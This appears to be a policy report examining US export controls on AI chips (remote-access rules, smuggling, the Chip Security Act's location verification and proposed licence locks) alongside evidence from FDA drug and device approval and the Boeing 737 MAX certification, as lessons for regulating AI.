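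BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the country tiers, the control on model weights and the program for approving data centers. The new rule affects fewer countries, but its threshold for renting is less than half the amount the old rule let a customer buy each year without a license.

### How much computing stays below the threshold

At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is between the level at which ControlAI would require a licence for a data center and the level at which Aguirre would require reporting. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips would take about 39 days to perform a training run of 10^24 FLOP, a little over a year for 10^25, and more than ten years for a frontier run of 10^26.

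The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. Renting a cluster of that size abroad would now require a licence. A company that rented 750 similar chips, just under the threshold, could do the same computing in about five months. The rule therefore does more to obstruct the largest training runs than to stop Chinese companies from training capable models.

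A company could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unrelated providers. Slow connections between providers would make it difficult to use all the chips for one training run, but the company could still use them to run finished models or many smaller experiments.

BIS set the threshold as a fixed number, as it did with the supercomputer limits of the 1990s. It takes 758 of Nvidia's H200s to exceed it, but only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. If BIS does not change the number, faster chips will bring much smaller customers under the rule.

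### Gaps in the law

The new control applies to data centers outside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The rule proposed in January 2024 would have required the American provider to identify such a customer and report some training runs.

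BIS may also lack the power to regulate renting at all. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly extended export control law to cloud services. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the House passed the bill, whose sponsor, Michael Lawler, called remote access "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule. BIS could reply that it is still regulating chips, by attaching conditions to their use after export. That argument is stronger for new sales than for chips that a foreign operator bought years ago without such conditions.

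BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing power. It urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals of this kind contestable. Operators that relied on the older cloud guidance could face penalties for business they had reason to think was legal.

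The government seems to have been divided over the rule. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

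### What the controls have done to Nvidia and to China

Nvidia has lost most of the large Chinese market, though Eastland reports that it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months ending in October 2026. American rules account for only part of the loss, because Chinese buyers can also choose domestic chips, and their government may encourage them to.

China has been developing substitutes for American AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law, because the chips might have been made with American technology without a licence. This warning and the 2026 limits on foreign manufacturing suggest that American officials take Chinese chips seriously. They do not show how many Nvidia chips the Chinese ones can replace, or whether China would have developed them more slowly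 without the controls. Chinese companies had reasons to depend less on American suppliers before 2022, but the controls made the need much more urgent.

The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to measure. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to the leading American models of late 2024, and Scher and colleagues estimated the Chinese lag at about six months in 2025. A gap that small could mean that the controls had failed, or that China would have matched American models without them. Chinese developers also had chips that were bought before the bans, rented or smuggled, and they could distill American models, so their progress is weak evidence of what strictly enforced controls would achieve.

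If all 900,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined computing power would be nearly 1,200 times the threshold for renting abroad. A policy that approves purchases on this scale can hardly keep China short of computing power, whatever it does about data centers in Malaysia. The administration could argue that it reviewed each of those sales, whereas nobody was reviewing the rentals.

### The arguments of industry and of security officials

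Chip companies argue that a ban costs them sales without depriving China of AI. They say Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's and write software for them, and Chinese manufacturers will use the income to improve their chips. Supercomputer makers made much the same argument in the 1980s. The argument is stronger now because China has large technology companies that can pay for a domestic alternative, but it depends on how fast Chinese factories can produce advanced chips without Western equipment.

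Data center operators object to having to investigate who owns their customers, monitor how customers use the chips and give commercially sensitive records to suppliers. A small operator may find it cheaper to turn away Chinese customers, even those that need less computing power than the threshold. The United States has changed its rules for countries such as Malaysia three times in two years, which gives them a reason to buy from other suppliers in the future.

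The security argument for licensing is that advanced models have military value. BIS lists weapons development, coordinated cyberespionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. Because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a military model, officials argue that they cannot wait for evidence of military use. On this view, delaying China by even a year or two is valuable because it gives the United States time to use better models for its own defense. The delay need not be permanent, but it has to be long enough to justify the lost sales and the incentive for China to make its own chips.

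Supporters of tighter controls can fairly answer those who cite China's progress by pointing out that the rules left renting chips largely open for three years and that the government licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for sale. But this history also weakens their case, because it suggests that an American government will not keep strict controls for long when a valuable company wants to sell.

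### The AI Overwatch Act and the defense bill

Congress may take away some of this discretion. The AI Overwatch Act, promoted by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as advanced as the Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes such sales, so the act would mainly prevent him or his officials from changing course. Eastland does not describe it as banning the less advanced H200, which BIS could apparently continue to license.

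The act also contains provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers. If Congress passes them, they could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority over renting. They would also make it harder for a later administration to drop the restriction the way the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule.

In 2025, Banks proposed a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove it from the annual defense authorization bill. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against the act.

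By then Nvidia's position in Washington had weakened. On the day of the hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the new defense bill. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after sale, and the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

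None of the three was law as of December 4. Negotiators expected to release the final text of the defense bill within days, and the White House usually seeks its last changes at that stage. Both houses must then pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president must sign it.

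## The Chip Security Act and the tracking of chips after sale

An export licence covers a particular buyer and place, but BIS has few ways to find out whether the chips stay there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips would fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026, and is half the number the American government approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

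The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip measures in the defense bill, would require exporters to use some method of detecting whether their chips have gone to a forbidden country.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. American indictments and journalists' investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum count. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and at the think tank CNAS have built statistical models that also allow for undiscovered schemes. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters greatly whether 50 or 90 percent of it is hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50 percent is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 percent is. Scher and colleagues' estimate of smuggled H100s covers a similarly wide range.

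In October 2026, Nvidia called the chip diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That statement doesn't cover any diversion they have missed, which is the part in dispute.

Prosecutions have covered only a small share of the trade. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that prosecutors have charged China-linked rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, or 1 percent of the 450,000.

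American authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, for alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says that it obeys export law and will cooperate. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, said the affair had increased his colleagues' support for it.

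The way companies sell chips helps smugglers. Factories outside the United States make most chips, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and through shipments via Southeast Asia. BIS looks for such diversion using trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' reports of their own violations and visits to buyers. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The devices can help build a criminal case, but investigators use them only on shipments they already suspect.

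### What the Act would require

A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The details below come from a further revision that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered that June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have altered some of them since, though Eastland's sources said in December that the chip bills had changed very little.

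The Act covers AI chips, and computers containing them, if they are already under export control and are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States. Chips bought from an American dealer and smuggled abroad may therefore have no tracking, unless the manufacturer installs the same software on everything it sells.

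Four kinds of "chip security mechanism" would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips or by another organization that the Commerce Department trusts
- ping-based location verification, in which a server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply
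- any other method that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary of Commerce decides which of these an exporter must use, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Japan might only have to sign a statement, while a Malaysian reseller's chips might have to respond to pings.

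Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose a rule, and a year to put a final rule into effect. If the president signed the defense bill in late December 2026, tracking would become mandatory in December 2027.

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original bill, was stricter in several ways.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
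|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on exported chips within 180 days | One of the four kinds of mechanism within a year |
| Stronger methods | Commerce studies them within a year and must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce studies them within two years and may require them |
| Smuggled chips | Commerce studies ways to change how they function | No instruction to require a kill switch |
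| Hardware | No limit on what Commerce may require | No instruction to require physical changes for location verification |
| News of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report it | The final rule may include a duty to report |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive any requirement |

To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that tracking unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and that its existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand.

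*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, did write against the bill in March 2026. But a House draft from August 2025 already gave Commerce a full year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), so any lobbying over the main deadline must have started before then.

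Some of the loosening came after the committee vote. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable." The June text requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so a department opposed to tracking could weaken the requirement by recommending very little.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly points out that the text calls the audits "periodic," and an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. Commerce could require unannounced audits in its rule.

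The bill says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Supporters sometimes overstate this protection against remote shutdown. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

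Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center and that a smuggler could fake them. A ping avoids both problems by relying on the speed at which signals travel:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
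2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and a round trip covers the distance twice, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, and use a limit of 1,500 km for the same reply.

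If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but ruling out China may be enough for a regulator whose main concern is China. If the landmark is in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could easily take up that time. Landmarks therefore need to be close to the data centers they check, especially near a border. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

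A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km. It could be in southern China, or just across the strait in Malaysia on a congested network. A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse, broken, switched off or part of a secure system that its owner keeps off the internet.

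Even a perfectly accurate location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' critical article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. Only the rules on remote use, which include checks on customers, address that difference.

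The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret and its software staying unaltered. A small smuggling ring might find it hard to extract the key or change the software, but a national government would have far more time, money and skill.

### Comparing the methods

The most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by its accuracy, its resistance to cheating, whether a regulator could verify the result and whether the check could be repeated over the chip's life.

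They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically, including pings, GPS and inferring its location from the networks it connects to. Only pings and physical inspections met all the criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would be expected to detect per dollar. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one server can check many chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. The share of smuggled chips that either method would catch remains uncertain because nobody knows how many chips are smuggled.

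CSET concludes that location verification, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost," would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money on evading it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. He and his colleagues would follow up suspicious results with physical inspections, and they think supporters have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

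The researchers would let companies choose their own method during a trial period, after which BIS could require whichever had worked best. The June 2026 text would allow this, but it would also allow owners' signed statements, which are not one of the two methods that met CSET's criteria.

CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise a ping could show that a chip was in Thailand without anyone knowing that it belonged in Japan. The Act allows Commerce to keep a record of locations and users but does not require it to, which Rehman also criticizes. CSET wants an independent organization certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest in reporting that its customers have moved them.

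### What tracking would cost

Servers are a small part of the expense. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The top of that range is still only about the price of 400 H100s.

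Staff would probably cost more than servers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, to write the rule, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

Ten people could not follow up many alerts. If exporters were tracking a million chips and 1 percent failed to answer in a given month, BIS would have 10,000 cases to explain. Most would probably be broken or disconnected machines, but someone would have to check. The Commerce Department fell badly behind on similar work once before, when it was inspecting computers in China.

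The budget office's estimate also leaves out most of what companies would spend. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence that the government is free to refuse, so under budget law a new condition on that licence does not count as a cost imposed on business. The office counted only what other firms in the supply chain would spend to provide required information, which it expected to be less than $214 million a year.

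### The industry's objections and Nvidia's private answer

In its March 2026 letter, the SIA called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical questions with them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

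Foster, who is promoting the bill, acknowledged that Nvidia never put the answer in writing. Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it. But Foster, a former particle physicist, has designed computer chips, and Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported before the bill's introduction that independent experts agreed with him that the tracking technology was readily available.

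Nvidia's products also support his account. By December 2025 the company had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. It later confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether the tool could stop smuggling. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang faced a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

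That makes it hard to keep calling tracking infeasible, but it is untested against customers who want to deceive it. Those who installed the tool before then did so voluntarily and had no reason to deceive it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet was guarding its own data centers against theft, and nobody running them wanted the system to fail.

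The companies' objection about timing is stronger if tracking needs new hardware, since major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary encryption key is already in the company's processors. If he is right, a software update would be enough, and IAPS estimates that one could be ready in as little as six months.

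Tracking could also reduce American companies' sales. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Security specialists say that a company can verify chips' locations without exposing its customers' data, but foreign buyers may not believe them and could choose Huawei to avoid a location signal required by the United States.

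The Act requires companies to check whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country, which they could do weekly or monthly without following its every movement. It does not require real-time tracking, which the critic in Tech Policy Press argues would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation that does not exist.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Under the Act, BIS might learn that a chip was in Shenzhen but could not switch it off. Foster's original plan, in spring 2025, would also have stopped chips from starting up without a valid export licence. The bill he and Huizenga introduced reduced this to a study. Foster now intends to propose compulsory operating licences in 2027, and each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

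In a typical design, the licence is a short digital message that identifies one chip and gives an expiry date. The issuer signs the message, and the chip checks the signature before it starts work. After that date, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new message. Aguirre's "governor" is similar, except that the permission covers an amount of computing.

Renewable licences would remove the biggest weakness of pings, which is that a smuggler can stop a chip from responding and go on using it. Such a chip's licence would soon expire, and the chip would stop working. The issuer could also refuse to renew a licence because of who was renting the chip, which could help enforce the rules on remote use.

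A 90-day licence would let a smuggler use a stolen chip for up to three months. A one-day licence would make the chip nearly worthless to him, but a fault at the issuer could then stop thousands of honest customers' machines within a day. Under either licence, the United States could shut down data centers in allied countries during a trade dispute, so those countries would have good reason to look for other suppliers.

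The technology is less mature than location verification. Chips already contain keys that can prove their identity, but Scher and colleagues have doubts about the security of current chips. Those doubts matter even more for a licence, because anyone who removed the lock could use the chip fully.

If Congress passed Foster's bill in 2027 and the lock required a new design, chips with the lock would probably not reach customers before 2029 or 2030. Older chips, including those already smuggled into China, would still run without a licence.

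## What approval of medicines, medical devices and aircraft has cost and prevented

Most of the evidence on requiring approval before release comes from medicine. Supporters of approval for AI cite the disasters that the FDA prevented, while opponents cite the medicines it delayed or discouraged. Economists have been estimating the losses from drug approval since the 1970s. The benefits are harder to measure, because there is no record of the people a drug would have hurt if it had gone on sale.

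### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A 1938 law required American drug companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the review, the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and almost nobody supervised tests on people.

That law was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused thousands of babies in other countries to be born with malformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked its sale because she thought the tests were inadequate. But the law barely regulated experimental use. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 known to be pregnant. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy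 gave birth to ten deformed babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

Congress responded with the 1962 amendments. Companies had to submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and had to prove in controlled studies that the drug did what they claimed. The amendments also ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA doesn't respond.

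A new drug today goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop them.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
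4. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.
5. The company submits all the results. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six for a drug that would be a major improvement. For a wholly new drug, the clock starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.
6. After approval, the company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

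The deadlines date from a 1992 law that lets the FDA charge companies fees and hire reviewers with the money. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, so the company still has to wait.

Fees speed up only the review, and producing the evidence takes much longer. According to figures Seidman quotes from the drug company Parke-Davis, its applications grew from 27 pages for one drug in 1938 to 430 pages for one in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine had about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

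### The fall in new drugs

From 1951 to 1962, before the amendments, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year. From 1963 to 1970 they introduced an average of 16.1. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how much of this drop the amendments had caused.

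Peltzman forecast the number of new drugs by assuming that companies develop more of them when they expect a larger market. He based the forecast on past prescriptions, spending on doctors' services and the number of drugs already introduced, fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole gap to the 1962 amendments.

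The law could still have helped patients if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but sales hardly dropped. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million by not buying ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

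One of Peltzman's own checks is less favorable to this conclusion than he suggests. Reviewers for the American Medical Association doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 drugs they evaluated from 1960 to 1962 (20 percent), but only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970 (about 10 percent). With so few drugs, the fall could be due to chance. The article also leaves out drug safety, which he treated separately, so its totals don't include the value of preventing another thalidomide.

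The most serious criticism is that the forecast accounts only for demand for drugs and attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the law, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who might have become more cautious whatever the law required. Better methods of detecting side effects also made testing more expensive, and companies had their own reasons to use them.

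Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the FDA's argument that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Most academic lists of major advances showed a decline, and new drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20 percent of sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5 percent for those introduced between 1967 and 1971.

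Britain is a better baseline than a forecast because its companies faced the same scientific limits and the same fear of another thalidomide, but did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. If the earlier ratio had held, Americans would have had a little over twice as many new drugs as they got, whereas Peltzman's forecast implies nearly three times as many. The British comparison may understate the effect of the amendments, because they also discouraged American companies, which had discovered many of the drugs sold in Britain. It is still strong evidence that the amendments considerably reduced the supply of new drugs, though probably by less than Peltzman claimed.

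The pharmacologist William Wardell studied individual drugs that were available in Britain but not in the United States. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost to side effects. One drug in this debate was practolol, a heart medicine that some asthma patients could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. In 1973 the United States seemed wrong to have refused it. Practolol became an argument for caution in the mid-1970s, when its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in Britain because they had damaged some patients' eyes.

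Some of the delay came from individual officials rather than the law. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block approvals distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency changed its procedures, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that it had improved markedly.

### What trials have caught

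Large trials have since stopped other harmful drugs. In December 2006 Pfizer ended a trial with about 15,000 patients of torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, after 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in the comparison group. The drug had changed patients' cholesterol as intended, so a smaller trial that measured only cholesterol would have made it look like a success. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which a product did well in phase 2 but phase 3 failed to confirm that it was effective, safe or both.

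These cases show that testing works, but they don't show how much testing companies would have done without a legal requirement. The requirement matters most when a company would prefer not to learn the results. Pfizer would have had reason to run a large trial anyway, because a drug that killed its customers would have led to lawsuits.

Medical devices allow a more direct test because Europe long let companies sell them on less evidence than the United States required. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the two systems and finds signs that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. In the study's economic model, the American requirements were about as strict as they should be, Europe would have gained from more testing, and both would benefit from closer monitoring after sale. This is the best evidence in this section that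 strict approval can do more good than harm, though it covers devices rather than drugs and depends on the model's assumptions.

### The first device of its kind

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. For most Class I devices, a company only has to register its factory. For Class II, it must usually show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For Class III, it generally needs clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III. The companies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in making regulation look expensive.

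Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent about 28 months in review, 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than later ones. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first of a new type got through review faster than later ones.

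Stern found that the novelty of the technology had little to do with approval times, but reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Small companies may be less able to cope with uncertainty about what evidence is required. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers.

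### Devices moved to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less strictly regulated class once it understands the risks. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses these moves to measure the burden of approval. It compares 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, with similar types that stayed in the same class. The moved and unmoved types had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the moves caused the later differences.

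| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 140 to 337 percent more | About 62 percent more, but uncertain |
| New firms | 600 percent more, counted by FDA submissions | 72 percent more, counted by patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32 percent lower |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, possibly more hospitalizations | 61 to 71 percent fewer hospitalizations |

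The 600 percent rise in new firms was from a low base. Each device type attracted about one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven every ten years afterward. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and the estimated fall in prices was less than half as large when he used human experts' matches instead.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalizations after deregulation mainly to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could often use FDA clearance as a defense in court. Moving a device to Class I removed that defense, which gave its maker more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greater among large firms, which cannot easily escape a judgment by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers already lacked the defense, and Rogers found no improvement in their safety.

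These results are good evidence against keeping strict rules on familiar, fairly safe products. They are much weaker evidence about new and dangerous ones, because the FDA relaxed the rules for device types that it already considered lower in risk. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to II worsens safety until the type is about 30 years old, and that moving one from II to I does so until about 63 years. Those ages are rough, particularly the first, which he inferred from few cases. But they fit the sensible idea that review is most useful while people are still learning how a product can fail.

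### The Boeing 737 MAX

Approval also requires enough qualified people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and *Certified Safe* uses this system as its model for AI. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed those employees itself, under FAA supervision.

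The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading made the software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

Investigators found that Boeing had made its MCAS software much more powerful during development, but that the FAA staff who needed to understand the change lacked full information about it. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about the software. A few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees to whom the agency had delegated authority.

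The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, also described a conflict of interest. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, although Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the pilot's slow response. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

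The FAA also reacted slowly to the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

The case shows that a government can keep the formal power to approve aircraft while losing the ability to judge them. It does not show that certification is useless, since commercial flying remained very safe overall. Ending delegation would be expensive. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Fees like the FDA's are another way to pay for expertise, and the reviewers still work for the government. An AI regulator would probably depend even more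 on the companies it oversees. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has a small staff, and developers control both the models and the computers that run them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes FDA-style approval for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that companies build applications on. The institute compares them to Class III medical devices because the models are complex and unfamiliar and could do serious harm. American officials also compared AI models to drugs in May 2026.

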